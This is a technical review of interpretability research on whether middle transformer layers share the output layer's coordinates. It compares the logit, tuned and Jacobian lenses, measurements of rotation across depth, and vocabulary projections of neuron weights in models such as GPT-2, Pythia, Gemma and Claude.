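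Much of the near-linearity between consecutive layers comes from the residual connection. Suppose a layer's update is a tenth as long as the state and has no linear relation to it. A multiple of the identity would still explain 1/(1 + 0.1²), or 99 per cent, of the variance in the next state. Razzhigaev and colleagues report that the updates are short compared with the state, and that linearity decreases significantly when they predict only the update. They also warn that a series of nearly linear layers can be clearly non-linear as a whole. If 32 layers each independently lost 1 per cent of the linearly predictable variance, the total loss would be about 28 per cent.

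Razzhigaev and colleagues tried to make the layers of small models less linear by training them with a penalty that pushes the states of neighbouring layers towards the same direction. The linearity score fell at every layer, although the penalty favours similarity, and a 650-million-parameter model's average score on a set of language tasks rose from 43.3 to 46.1. They suspect that the model compensates for the penalty with more non-linear processing. Linearity and cosine similarity can also diverge because a large constant vector shared by all states raises the cosine between layers but disappears when the mean is subtracted to measure linearity.

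Later results on whether layer updates are linear are mixed. Oskin (2026), in *Through the Looking Glass*, found that about three quarters of what a layer adds in a twelve-layer GPT-2-style model is a fixed linear map of the state it receives, so the residual connection isn't the only cause of that model's near-linearity. *The Depth Flow of Token Representations Is Nonlinear* (2026) compressed the states of Pythia 160M and 410M to 16 numbers and found that a quadratic map predicted the change at every layer better than a linear one did. These findings are compatible, because a mostly linear update can have a non-linear remainder large enough to measure. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026) computes the linearity score, with and without the residual connection, for models that also process images.

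None of these scores is evidence of shared coordinates. In the rotated toy network, the linearity score is exactly 1.

### Rotations measured in 2026

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* measures rotation separately from other kinds of change. Oskin trained nine twelve-layer models of the smallest GPT-2 size, differing only in random seed, and kept the five that trained successfully. The directions of a set of concepts turned by about 29 degrees from each layer to the next. To test whether this was a shared rotation, Oskin fitted a rotation to about 250,000 hidden states, without using the concepts, and applied it to the concept directions. It predicted their arrangement at the next layer with an R² (the share of variance explained) of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when assuming the directions had not moved. The lower figure is consistent with the measured angle, since the squared cosine of 29 degrees is also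 0.76.

The most direct evidence about the output layer comes from comparing models trained from different seeds. Oskin aligned two such models by their unembeddings, with an R² of 0.81, but their middle-layer concept directions were still 89.7 degrees apart on average, close to the 91.4 degrees between random directions. Repeated measurements within one model were only about 20 degrees apart. If the concepts lay along directions of the unembedding in the middle layers, aligning the unembeddings should have brought them together. This is strong evidence against native alignment for these concepts, though it comes from a single 125-million-parameter design.

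Oskin's other argument is weaker. In the middle layers, the logits of the attention outputs and of the feed-forward outputs are both nearly at right angles to the model's final logits. Oskin concludes that the model works in directions the unembedding discards. But the angle shows only that the middle layers are not yet writing the final answer, and they could still be using the output layer's coordinates. If the answer were "Paris", for example, a vector that promotes "king" along the unembedding's row for "king" would also look unrelated to the final logits.

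Across the late layers (8 to 11), the best single rotation accounted for only 38 per cent of the change, and 64 per cent of the resulting state was new content. Oskin takes this to mean that the model adds the answer instead of rotating older material towards the output. But these layers could still be using addition to convert information they already hold. For example, a layer could read gender from a direction that the unembedding ignores, then add the difference between the unembedding's rows for "queen" and "king".

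An experiment by Oskin suggests why a network might move its axes between layers. Oskin took the vectors that attention averages across positions and rotated them 10 degrees towards the final logits. The loss rose 64 times as much as it did after a random rotation of the same size. The difference nearly vanished when Oskin switched off the averaging between positions. Oskin's explanation is that averaging vectors written in output coordinates would blur each position's prediction with those of its neighbours, so a network benefits from doing some of its work in other coordinates. The ratio fell from 64 to 16 at 40 degrees, where random rotations also did serious damage.

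The rotation also can't be explained as a mere relabelling of the weights. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) shows that RMSNorm allows only rotations combined with a uniform change of scale, and that skip connections tie all layers to one shared basis. So if features change direction between layers, some layer has to compute the change. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) finds that networks learn to do this during training. It examines each layer's derivative, the matrix that describes how small changes in the input state affect the output state, and scores its symmetry. A score near 1 means that the matrix stretches the state along fixed axes without turning it. Training lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers and from 0.64 to 0.43 in the early layers, but only from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late layers. What the layers themselves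 compute remains far from symmetric at every depth, so much of the late symmetry comes from the identity in the skip connection.

The largest comparison of models is in *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), which covers 23 models from seven groups of developers. It reports the cosine between a concept's direction at an entry layer and at an exit layer, averaged over concepts, and a rate of rotation per layer. A selection:

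| Model | Entry–exit cosine | Rotation per layer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (smallest) | 0.103 | 0.586 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.236 | 0.307 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.249 | 0.541 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.237 | 0.257 |
| OPT-125M | 0.272 | 0.189 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.205 | 0.343 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.348 | 0.118 |

These cosines correspond to angles of about 70 to 84 degrees. The direction changes a lot with depth but is partly preserved, since random vectors of these widths would typically have cosines below 0.04. The direction of a linear feature at one depth is therefore a poor guide to its direction at a distant depth.

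### What gradual drift implies about distance from the last layer

If drift is gradual, a layer's mismatch with the unembedding should grow with the number of layers above it. How fast it grows depends on whether successive turns add up, which can't be determined from the angle per layer alone. Turns of 29 degrees in the same plane would put a feature almost at right angles to its starting direction after three layers. If each turn went in an unrelated direction, the cosine between the feature's current and starting directions would shrink by a factor of about 0.87 per layer, leaving 0.51 after five layers and 0.23 after eleven.

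*Through the Looking Glass* measures drift relative to the output. Oskin found that a vector written before the second layer keeps about a tenth of its direction by the readout, while one written in the last third of the network keeps up to eight tenths. The trend reverses only at the last layer, where less of a write survives. Oskin also tested whether connections between components in different layers show up in the same model's weights. The correlation was −0.02 when the earlier component was described through the unembedding and the later one in its own layer's coordinates, but 0.28 when both were described in the later layer's coordinates. Using the output's coordinates for the earlier component had hidden real connections.

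The last layer breaks the smooth pattern in other models too. Belrose and colleagues found a sharp change in covariance there, and Oskin cites work by Bhattacharya and Kolli on six instruction-tuned models in which the part of the change that a rotation can't explain was largest at the final step. The logit lens may therefore decode even the state just before the last layer poorly, and a translator for that layer may have more to correct than you would expect from its distance to the output.

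Drift may depend more on relative depth than on the number of layers crossed. Pythia 12B has 36 layers and Pythia 70M has six, but their entry–exit cosines are almost the same, and concept representations rotate about half as much per layer in the larger model. If this held generally, deeper models would spread a similar amount of drift over more layers, and the logit lens would start to give sensible readings at a similar fraction of the depth rather than a fixed number of layers from the end.

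Drift in concept directions doesn't predict how well the logit lens works on a particular model. OPT-125M has a slightly higher entry–exit cosine than GPT-2 XL, but the lens mostly returns the input token in OPT-125M, while in GPT-2 XL it gives sensible guesses by the middle layers. The lens depends only on the part of the hidden state that lies along the directions separating tokens in the unembedding. That part can stay fairly stable while the rest of the state rotates, and it can also mostly encode the input token even when the state barely rotates.

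## What does the Jacobian lens show about the middle layers?

A tuned-lens translator corrects for drift, but its training rewards anything that helps predict the output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) obtain a correcting map without training one. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how the later layers respond to small changes in a middle state, averaged over many texts. A sensible reading from either lens doesn't prove that the middle layers already share the output layer's geometry. But comparing the Jacobian lens's map with the identity matrix shows how far the directions that promote a word in the middle layers are from that word's row in the unembedding.

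### An average derivative in place of a trained map

Suppose we add a tiny vector δ to the state at layer ℓ and position t. The change travels up through the later layers at that position, and attention carries it to later positions as well. To first order, the final state at position t′ changes by

(∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)) δ

The d × d matrix in brackets is a Jacobian. Each of its entries gives the effect of one coordinate of the middle state on one coordinate of the final state. The network is not linear, so the Jacobian varies from text to text. Gurnee and colleagues average it over the positions t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens:

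J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t), with t′ ≥ t

To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and apply the logit lens to the result:

JacobianLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

If J_ℓ is the identity, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Before normalization, the score of token v is the dot product of h_ℓ with J_ℓᵀu_v, where u_v includes the gains. The vector J_ℓᵀu_v is the token's Jacobian direction at layer ℓ.

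For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues differentiate the state that enters the last layer, because including that layer sometimes made the readings noisier. This version of the lens relies on the unembedding being able to read the last layer's input. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* points out that the published code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, where the states have unusual statistics.

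In the rotated toy network, where the last layer turns (1, 7) back to (7, −1), the Jacobian is the same for every text and equals the translator [0 1; −1 0]. Averaging matters when the later layers treat texts differently. The network that holds "king" as (7, 1) computes "queen" in its last layer when the sentence asks for the king's wife. If that layer flips the sign of the second coordinate in one sentence out of ten, the average derivative for this coordinate is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The Jacobian lens therefore maps (7, 1) to (7, 0.8), which it correctly decodes as "king".

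In one idealized case, linear regression and the average Jacobian agree exactly. If the states have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and the final state f depends on nothing but h, then Stein's lemma gives

E[∂f/∂h] = E[f(h) (h − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹

The right-hand side is the matrix from a linear regression of the final state on the middle state, much like those Yom Din and colleagues fitted. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) report in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* that Yan and colleagues used this lemma to explain the Jacobian lens, but object that real hidden states are far from Gaussian because of outlier dimensions and massive activations.

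The other condition fails too. Suppose the model takes its answer from an earlier position, and the current state only correlates with that answer. A regression would still use the current state to predict the answer, but the derivative would not reflect the correlation, because changing the state would not change the answer. This is why Gurnee and colleagues call the tuned lens correlational and their own method causal. The Jacobian lens also includes effects on later positions, which a translator's training leaves out, and it has no constant term.

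### Readings from Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee and colleagues give each layer's position as a percentage of the model's depth and sample 25 roughly evenly spaced layers. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the Jacobian lens returns mostly noise. From about 38 to 92 per cent, it usually returns words related to the text, including some that occur in neither the prompt nor the answer. In the last few layers, it switches to the token the model is about to write.

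In one prompt, the model must silently evaluate 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens shows "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven", and finally the letters that complete "crookedly".

Several statistics set the boundaries of the band. The lens's top tokens almost never include the model's next token in the early layers, but include it slightly more often in the band and much more often in the final layers. Within the band, the same top token also tends to recur at neighbouring positions, as expected if the lens is picking up a topic rather than the next word.

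These statistics all depend on the lens, which might fail in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a test without it. They replaced a country's input embedding with a mixture of two countries' embeddings, and measured where the resulting state lay between the states for the two pure inputs. In the early layers, its position followed the mixture smoothly. From about 38 per cent of the depth, it stayed near one end and jumped to the other when the mixture passed a threshold. So something does change around that depth, but the test doesn't show whether earlier layers hold concepts that the lens misses, and Gurnee and colleagues leave that question open.

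The order of the readings has better support. When Claude Opus 4.5 completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", the lens ranks 21 first at around 71 per cent of the model's depth, 42 about eight points later, and 49 only near the end. Gurnee and colleagues then changed each value without the lens, by adding a difference between average states. Changing 21 flipped the answer only at around 71 per cent of the depth, changing 42 only at around 79 per cent, and changing 49 only in the last few layers.

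### Three lenses on the same prompts

On a question that requires the model to identify Mars and name its colour, the Jacobian lens returns "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also returns "Mars" and "red" in the upper layers, but below 58 per cent of the model's depth it returns fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens returns "red" from 38 per cent onwards. At some layers its list also includes "Mars", ranked below possible answers to the question.

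To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts with known intermediate words that don't appear in the prompt and aren't the predicted next token. A lens succeeds if the word is among its top k tokens at any layer, and the overall score combines many values of k. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step questions and word associations, and substantial for the other four sets, which include rhyming verse and arithmetic with several operations. The tuned lens scored lower than both.

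This test favours lenses that are not designed to predict the next token. The tuned lens found almost nothing for word associations and verse, where the next token at the chosen position is a full stop or a line break. A lens trained to predict a line break is unlikely to reveal a planned rhyme. Effects on later positions don't fully explain the difference, though, because versions of the Jacobian lens that count only the current position gave similar results.

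The ranking reverses when the lenses are judged by how well they match the model's own next-token distribution. The tuned lens is best at every depth, and the Jacobian lens is worse than even the logit lens through most of the network. Reports that the tuned lens "works better" and reports that it "skips steps" are therefore compatible, because they use different criteria.

### How far is the map from the identity?

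The cosine between a token's Jacobian direction and its unembedding row measures drift independently of norm growth. It is 1 for every token if J_ℓ is a positive multiple of the identity. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over Sonnet 4.5's vocabulary. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) measured it for 203 words in Gemma-3-4B-it, an open Google model with 34 layers.

| Approximate depth | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma-3-4B-it |
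|---|---|---|
| 24 per cent | near 0 | 0.06 |
| 59 per cent | about 0.7 | 0.31 |
| 97 per cent | close to 1 | 0.79 |

For comparison, two random vectors in Gemma's 2,560 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude. Even at layer 33 of 34, a word's two directions in Gemma are 38 degrees apart. The models may differ partly because the lens for Sonnet 4.5 leaves out the last layer.

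The Jacobian lens and the logit lens can give very different readings even when the cosine between their directions is 0.7. In Sonnet 4.5, they rarely agree on the top token between 38 and 58 per cent of the depth, although the cosine climbs steeply there. At 0.7, about half of the Jacobian direction's squared length is at right angles to the row, and the state may vary a great deal along that part. Both studies also compare single tokens rather than differences between them. A component common to all the rows could raise the cosine without affecting any log-odds.

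The values near zero don't show that the early layers have nothing in common with the output layer. The residual connection carries a state only to the final state at the same position, and any effect on later positions has to pass through attention. A sequence of 128 tokens has 8,256 pairs of positions with t′ ≥ t, and only 128 of them have t′ = t. These 128 may well have larger effects than the others. Still, J_ℓ can be far from the identity because attention writes a word's information in new directions, even if the unembedding's coordinates remain valid at the original position. The cosine for a Jacobian restricted to t′ = t would test native alignment more directly.

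The low cosines in the early layers also have a simpler cause. Ostrow and colleagues split J_ℓ into separate channels, each of which takes in one direction q_i, multiplies it by a strength σ_i, and writes out a direction p_i. The Jacobian direction of token v is then

J_ℓᵀu_v = Σ_i σ_i (p_i · u_v) q_i

If a few strengths are much larger than the rest, all token directions lie close to the span of the same few q_i. Gurnee and colleagues find this in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5. A lens with such directions barely distinguishes between tokens, whatever the state contains.

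The tuned lens seems to show the opposite for the same layers, but its result isn't evidence that they share the output layer's geometry either. In the first third of Sonnet 4.5, the cosine between the tuned lens's token directions and the unembedding rows is about 0.9. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the lens's trained constant, its readings became almost identical to those of the logit lens, which are meaningless at that depth. Nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage there therefore came from the constant. Its matrix starts at the identity and will stay near it if changing it doesn't improve the predictions, which keeps the token directions close to the unembedding rows.

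### Swapping one word for another

To test whether the model uses the Jacobian directions, Gurnee and colleagues exchange two of them. With v_a and v_b as the directions of two words, they write the state as

h = c_a v_a + c_b v_b + rest

where the rest is at right angles to both. They swap the numbers c_a and c_b, leave the rest alone, and let the model continue. They usually do this at every position and over a range of middle layers.

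Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens reads "spider" in the middle layers, though the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Replacing "spider" with "ant" there changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions of this kind, with the replacement drawn at random from the same category, the swap produced the matching new answer 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

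Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate word, such as "spider", took effect earlier than direct swaps of the answer, such as "8" for "6", by a median of about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If swapping "spider" changed the answer only because its direction overlaps with the direction for "8", both swaps should work at the same depth.

They also tested whether the same swap works for different questions. Exchanging "France" for "China" should change the capital, the language and the continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap gave the right new answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of the 48 with number words. Failures were most common where the original word's Jacobian direction was only weakly present in the state.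 The model may calculate with small numbers in some other way, or represent them along directions that the lens doesn't capture.

The result most relevant to native alignment is that, in all three Claude models, swaps along the Jacobian directions changed the answer substantially more often than swaps along the unembedding's rows or the tuned lens's directions. So the middle layers contain directions that belong to particular words and that later layers compute with, but these directions need not match the output layer's rows for those words. The softmax alone cannot explain these directions, because they also depend on later layers treating them in much the same way across texts.

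Most of what the model represents about a concept lies outside these directions. For 90 two-step questions, Gurnee and colleagues took the average state over prompts that imply the same intermediate concept and subtracted the average over all concepts. They then split the result into a part that 25 Jacobian directions could reproduce and a remainder. The first part held only about 10 to 15 per cent of the variance, yet swapping it produced the new answer in 61 per cent of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 28 per cent. When they kept the concept's Jacobian coordinates fixed in later layers, swapping the remainder produced the new answer in only 6 per cent of trials.

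The choice of directions may explain some of this contrast. Gurnee and colleagues report that feed-forward layers in the middle band amplify Jacobian directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones, which gives an edit along them an advantage over an edit of the same size in other directions.

### Two kinds of direction in Gemma

Zahedi and colleagues ran an independent test on Gemma-3-4B-it, using a Jacobian lens that others had fitted to Wikipedia text. They gave the model five countries with their capitals, then a sixth country. In one experiment, they added a vector for a different capital to the state at the last position, scaling the vector to the same length as the state. In the other, they removed the country's direction at the position of its name and added another country's direction at twice the strength they had removed.

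Unembedding rows worked better for adding a capital, and Jacobian directions worked better for swapping countries. When Zahedi and colleagues added a capital's unembedding row at the last position, that capital became the top prediction for at least 90 per cent of items from layer 7 on. Adding the capital's Jacobian direction reached this level only at layer 28. In the country swap at layer 20, the Jacobian directions succeeded for 73 per cent of pairs and the unembedding rows for 2 per cent. On a set of questions about products and their makers, the rates were 45 per cent for the Jacobian directions and 16 per cent for the unembedding rows.

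A vector at the last position only has to reach the final state directly above it, and the residual connection can carry it there. The country's name must first influence a later position through attention. Gemma's middle layers therefore seem to pass on a vector written in the output layer's coordinates nearly unchanged, while attention reads a country's identity along other directions. However, the first result depends on a very large artificial vector and doesn't show that the model writes its own early guesses in the output layer's coordinates.

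Swapping Jacobian directions worked for at most 1 per cent of pairs on antonyms and on translation from English to French. Copying the whole state from a prompt with the other word worked for 80 to 88 per cent, so the state did contain the information. At layer 4, the lens ranked these words about 200th at their own positions, whereas it ranked countries first or second from layer 1 on. Zahedi and colleagues found that words with more dictionary senses ranked lower. They suggest that averaging over contexts preserves a word's consistent effects, and that this works better for names than for a word like "flat", which has 24 senses.

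They also found a case in which a correct reading has no influence on the answer. When Gemma is asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, "Texas" is readable at two positions, the name of the city and the end of the question. Across questions of this type, swapping the state or country at the city's name could redirect the answer 92 to 98 per cent of the time. The model did not use the state or country that was readable at the end of the question.

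### What survives the averaging

Ostrow and colleagues work out which directions an average Jacobian favours. Take a direction v of length 1, and let K be the Jacobian for one text and one distance between positions. The strength with which the lens responds to v is a product of three factors:

‖J_ℓ v‖ = a(v) · ρ_τ(v) · ρ_c(v)

The first, a(v), is the average length of Kv, which measures how strongly the final states respond. The second, ρ_τ(v), is the share of this response that remains after averaging over distances. The third, ρ_c(v), is the share of that averaged response that remains after also averaging over texts. Both shares are between 0 and 1 and are high when the responses point the same way each time.

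In the toy network that flips gender in one sentence out of ten, the response always has length 1 and ρ_c is 0.8. If the network flipped gender in half of the sentences, ρ_c would be 0, and the lens would not detect gender even though every answer depended on it.

The formula does not measure how much the states vary along v. Consistent with this, Gurnee and colleagues found that the Jacobian directions active at one time, typically about 25, explain at most 10 per cent of the states' variance beyond what random directions explain.

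To test the formula, Ostrow and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model with three hidden variables. They varied how long each variable persisted, how fast it changed from token to token, and how often a second signal reversed its meaning. The strongest directions in the average Jacobian followed the predicted order in nearly all runs. The reversal test was noisier, and a variable whose meaning reversed half the time kept a much higher ρ_c than the theory allows. The formula covers only effects on later positions, so it leaves out the residual path to the final state at the same position.

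For full-sized models, their evidence is narrower. In four open language models, the strengths σ_i of the average Jacobian differed clearly from those of the Jacobians for individual texts, so the matrix in the lens may not resemble anything the model does on any single text. The matrix is also a first-order approximation, valid for small changes, but the lens applies it to the entire state and the swaps make sizeable edits.

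Because each Jacobian direction belongs to one token, the lens can show "blackmail" only as "black" and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to get around this by building a vector for each of about 12,700 common words. They averaged the model's states just before the word was due to appear and corrected for the covariance of the states. Swapping the vectors for Tchaikovsky and Beethoven changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, which swapping the Jacobian directions for the first fragments of the names could not do. But these vectors are based on correlation, like the tuned lens, and their readings also sometimes skipped to the answer.

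A vocabulary has many more tokens than the state has dimensions, so many combinations of Jacobian directions add up to the same state. Gurnee and colleagues pick one by allowing only a few directions with positive weights. The resulting list of active concepts therefore depends partly on that rule. The researchers also could not make sense of some of their readings.

A newer version, the J++-lens, is meant to reduce the noise from averaging over dissimilar contexts. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey sort each layer's states into eight clusters, average the Jacobian within each, and combine the eight matrices with positive or negative weights. They choose the weights so that the lens recovers known intermediate words on a set of labelled questions. The readings improve, but the map is again partly fitted, so its success at finding intermediate words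 is weaker evidence about the layer's geometry.

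## Do directions taken from the unembedding work inside the middle layers?

The lenses decode whole hidden states, which mix contributions from every earlier layer. We can test native alignment more narrowly by examining the weights, because each neuron writes one fixed vector. If a middle layer writes in the output layer's coordinates, many of these vectors should point towards the unembedding rows of related words. We can also test it by intervening with a vector chosen for its position relative to those rows, which should change the model's answers as the unembedding predicts.

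### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

A feed-forward layer adds the sum

Σ_i m_i v_i, with m_i = f(k_i · x)

to the residual stream. Here x is the state that the layer receives, k_i and v_i are the input and output vectors of neuron i, m_i is its activation, and f is a simple non-linear function.

Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, decode v_i directly. They multiply it by the unembedding, which gives each token w the score u_w · v_i. Leaving the final normalization aside, adding m_i v_i to a state multiplies the weight of token w in the softmax by

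exp(m_i u_w · v_i)

In the toy model, a neuron with the output vector (0, −1) and an activation of 0.5 multiplies the weight of "queen" by about 2.7, divides the weight of "king" by the same amount and leaves the weight of "table" unchanged.

This applies the logit lens to a weight vector. It describes the vector's direct effect on the output through the residual connection. For every layer except the last, it leaves out what later layers compute from the vector.

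Leaving out the normalization does limited harm. When Geva and colleagues normalized GPT-2's output vectors before decoding them, the top 30 tokens overlapped with the original lists by 64.5 per cent on average. Dividing a vector by its standard deviation doesn't change the order of the tokens, so the differences must come from the gain, the bias and the subtraction of the mean.

### How often do related words come out?

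Geva and colleagues drew ten neurons at random from each layer of the 12-layer GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students in language processing read the top 30 tokens of each neuron and marked any pattern that at least four of them shared, such as mammals or past-tense verbs. For comparison, they did the same for ten random vectors with the same mean and standard deviation as the real ones, and for the complete outputs of feed-forward layers. The shares of top tokens that fitted some pattern were:

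| Vectors decoded | GPT-2 | WikiLM |
|---|---|---|
| Single neurons | 37% | 55.1% |
| Random vectors | 16% | 22.7% |
| Whole feed-forward outputs | 46% | 39.4% |
| Whole feed-forward outputs, without patterns of common words and punctuation | 11.8% | 19.7% |

The top tokens for one GPT-2 neuron included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". Patterns of meaning alone covered 24.9 per cent of the top tokens for real GPT-2 neurons and 4 per cent for random vectors. Patterns appeared at every depth, covering 20 to 65 per cent of the top tokens in GPT-2's layers and 40 to 70 per cent in WikiLM's.

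This is evidence of some alignment even in early layers, since a network with arbitrarily rotated coordinates should do no better than the random vectors. But the random vectors still averaged about half a pattern each, so a search through 36,864 of them, one for each neuron in this GPT-2, would turn up about 18,000 patterns. Anyone who presents only the best examples can therefore make a meaningless projection look good. Belrose and colleagues had a similar problem with shuffled weights.

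The last row of the table shows that the complete output of a layer is less readable than a random vector once the common words are removed. A layer may therefore contain many readable neurons and still produce an output that the unembedding can't decode, presumably because the output sums many concepts and none stands out.

Geva and colleagues also argue that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens. In a 24-layer GPT-2, they examined tokens that a feed-forward update moved to the top of the logit lens's ranking and that stayed there to the end. Among the ten neurons that contributed most to the update, the strongest push towards such a token averaged 8.5 logits. For tokens that an update displaced from the top, the strongest push averaged 4.0 logits and the average push was close to zero. This is weak evidence about which coordinates the model uses, because the ranking and the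 pushes are both calculated with the unembedding. A token that rises in the ranking must therefore have gained in logits, whatever the model's coordinates are.

### Extending the projection to attention

In *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) projected all the weights of GPT-2, including the attention weights, onto the vocabulary. One matrix in each attention head determines what the head writes when it reads a given vector. Projecting both sides of this matrix onto the vocabulary gives every pair of tokens a score for how strongly reading the first promotes the second. A head in layer 20 of the 24-layer GPT-2 pairs "on" with "behalf" and "during" with "periods".

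Dar and colleagues chose a few of the model's 384 heads by hand as examples, and several of these are in the last quarter of the network. They sampled the example neurons at random, but only from the about 5 per cent whose input and output vectors shared at least 15 per cent of their top 100 tokens.

They also ran the model on 60 film reviews and compared each state's top tokens with those of the most active neurons and attention vectors in the same layer. These overlapped more than they did when the state was replaced with a randomly chosen one. Some overlap with the original state is inevitable, though, because the layer has just added many of these vectors to it.

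Comparing separately trained models is more informative. Dar and colleagues took copies of BERT trained from different random seeds, projected the weights of each through its own embedding matrix, and matched the layers whose projections were most strongly correlated. Most layers matched the layer at the same depth in the other model. Without the projection, the matching looked random. This suggests that the middle layers have a stable relation to the vocabulary, since otherwise the projection should have made no difference.

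This result and Oskin's can both be true, even though his concept directions remained almost at right angles after he aligned two models by their unembeddings. Matching layers only requires the right pair to have a slightly higher average correlation than the others, so most of each vector can be unrelated to the vocabulary. BERT also uses the same matrix for its input embedding and its output, so the matching may depend on how layers read input words. The same ambiguity affects all the evidence about early layers from GPT-2's projections.

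In a stricter test, Dar and colleagues used the two models' embedding matrices to convert states from the 24-layer GPT-2 into the coordinates of the 12-layer one. They then passed the converted states to the smaller model's last three layers, which they had fine-tuned to classify film reviews. Accuracy rose clearly above chance in only three of eleven runs. In those runs it reached about 70 per cent, but only with states from the larger model's top layers.

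Oddly, the changes that this fine-tuning made to the weights decoded to words such as "masterpiece" and "incompetence" in the matrices that read from the residual stream, but not in those that write to it. This may be because the fine-tuned model ends in a classifier instead of the unembedding, so its last layers no longer have to write vectors that decode to words.

### At what depth do neurons point at particular words?

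*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses a statistic instead of human readers. For each neuron, it takes the cosines between the neuron's output vector and all the unembedding rows, and measures how peaked their distribution is by its kurtosis, the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, in units of the standard deviation. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. If 100 of 50,000 tokens lie ten standard deviations above the mean of the rest, the kurtosis rises to about 16, and the skew, which measures asymmetry, rises from 0 to about 1.5. For random cosines in the 1,024 dimensions of the 24-layer GPT-2, ten standard deviations is about 0.31.

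A prediction neuron has high kurtosis and positive skew because it raises the logits of a small set of tokens and leaves the others almost unchanged. One such neuron promotes years between 1700 and 2050. A suppression neuron also has high kurtosis, but its skew is negative. Suppression neurons fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress, which suggests that they moderate a prediction that other neurons have already produced.

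In five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards, until suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them at the very end. The pattern is largely the same in five Pythia models, which have separate input and output matrices, so tied embeddings cannot explain it. The paper limits Geva and colleagues' claim to late feed-forward layers and adds that these layers suppress concepts as well as promote them. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) also reports that such neurons tend to appear in the last layers of OLMo-7B, a newer open model.

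The statistic covers every neuron, so it avoids the problem of selected examples. It is also compatible with the patterns that the annotators found at every depth. Four related words in a list of 30 may reflect only a slight bias towards a topic, whereas high kurtosis requires some tokens to lie far from the rest.

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, build these neurons into an account of what GPT-2, Pythia and Microsoft's Phi models do at each depth. They propose four stages:

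1. Detokenization: the first layers combine neighbouring tokens into words and names.
2. Feature engineering: the layers up to about the middle work out properties of the text. Probes get better here, but the logit lens gets hardly any closer to the final prediction.
3. Prediction ensembling: from about the middle, many prediction neurons jointly turn those properties into candidate tokens.
4. Residual sharpening: the last layers remove material that would add noise to the prediction, and suppression neurons outnumber prediction neurons.

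Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages fuzzy. They take the flat logit-lens curve in the second stage to mean that the model is still preparing features and has not begun to predict. But the curve and the neurons' projections would also be flat if the model had already begun to predict in other coordinates. Both measures depend on the unembedding, so one cannot be used to check the other. If the model does begin to predict in other coordinates, the third stage could be partly a conversion into the output layer's coordinates.

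Their interventions are evidence against a sudden change of coordinates in the middle layers. Removing a middle layer or swapping two neighbouring ones left most predictions intact, and swapping did less damage. If a single layer changed the coordinates, swapping it with its neighbour would probably disrupt the predictions. Swapping the last two layers severely damaged predictions in the Pythia models but largely preserved them in GPT-2.

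Oskin's 12-layer models show a similar late change in what each layer writes. In the middle layers, the logits of the feed-forward outputs are nearly at right angles to the final logits, but the angle falls to about 55 degrees over the last four layers. For the attention outputs, the angle stays between 75 and 96 degrees throughout. On average, the model's final prediction ranked first in the logit lens from layer 9.2 onward, and at 39 per cent of positions it ranked first only at the last layer.

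### Comparing a concept's direction with the unembedding rows

A neuron may not represent a concept, so the most direct test would start from a concept whose direction is known. For gender, one could find the direction at each layer with a probe, a difference between average states, or a sparse autoencoder (a network trained to rewrite each state as a sum of a few directions). One could then compute the cosine between that direction and the difference between the unembedding rows for "queen" and "king". Few such comparisons seem to have been published. Ma and Wolfinger observe that most geometric studies concern the output layer, while studies of middle layers usually define a concept as a direction found by a sparse autoencoder.

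*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025) comes close to testing this. It takes steering vectors for several behaviours of reasoning models from each layer and measures each vector's highest cosine similarity with any row of the input embedding or the unembedding. In the Llama model, the vectors from early layers are very similar to rows of the input embedding. The Qwen model does not show this, and the paper uses the difference to explain why the best layers for steering differ between the two models.

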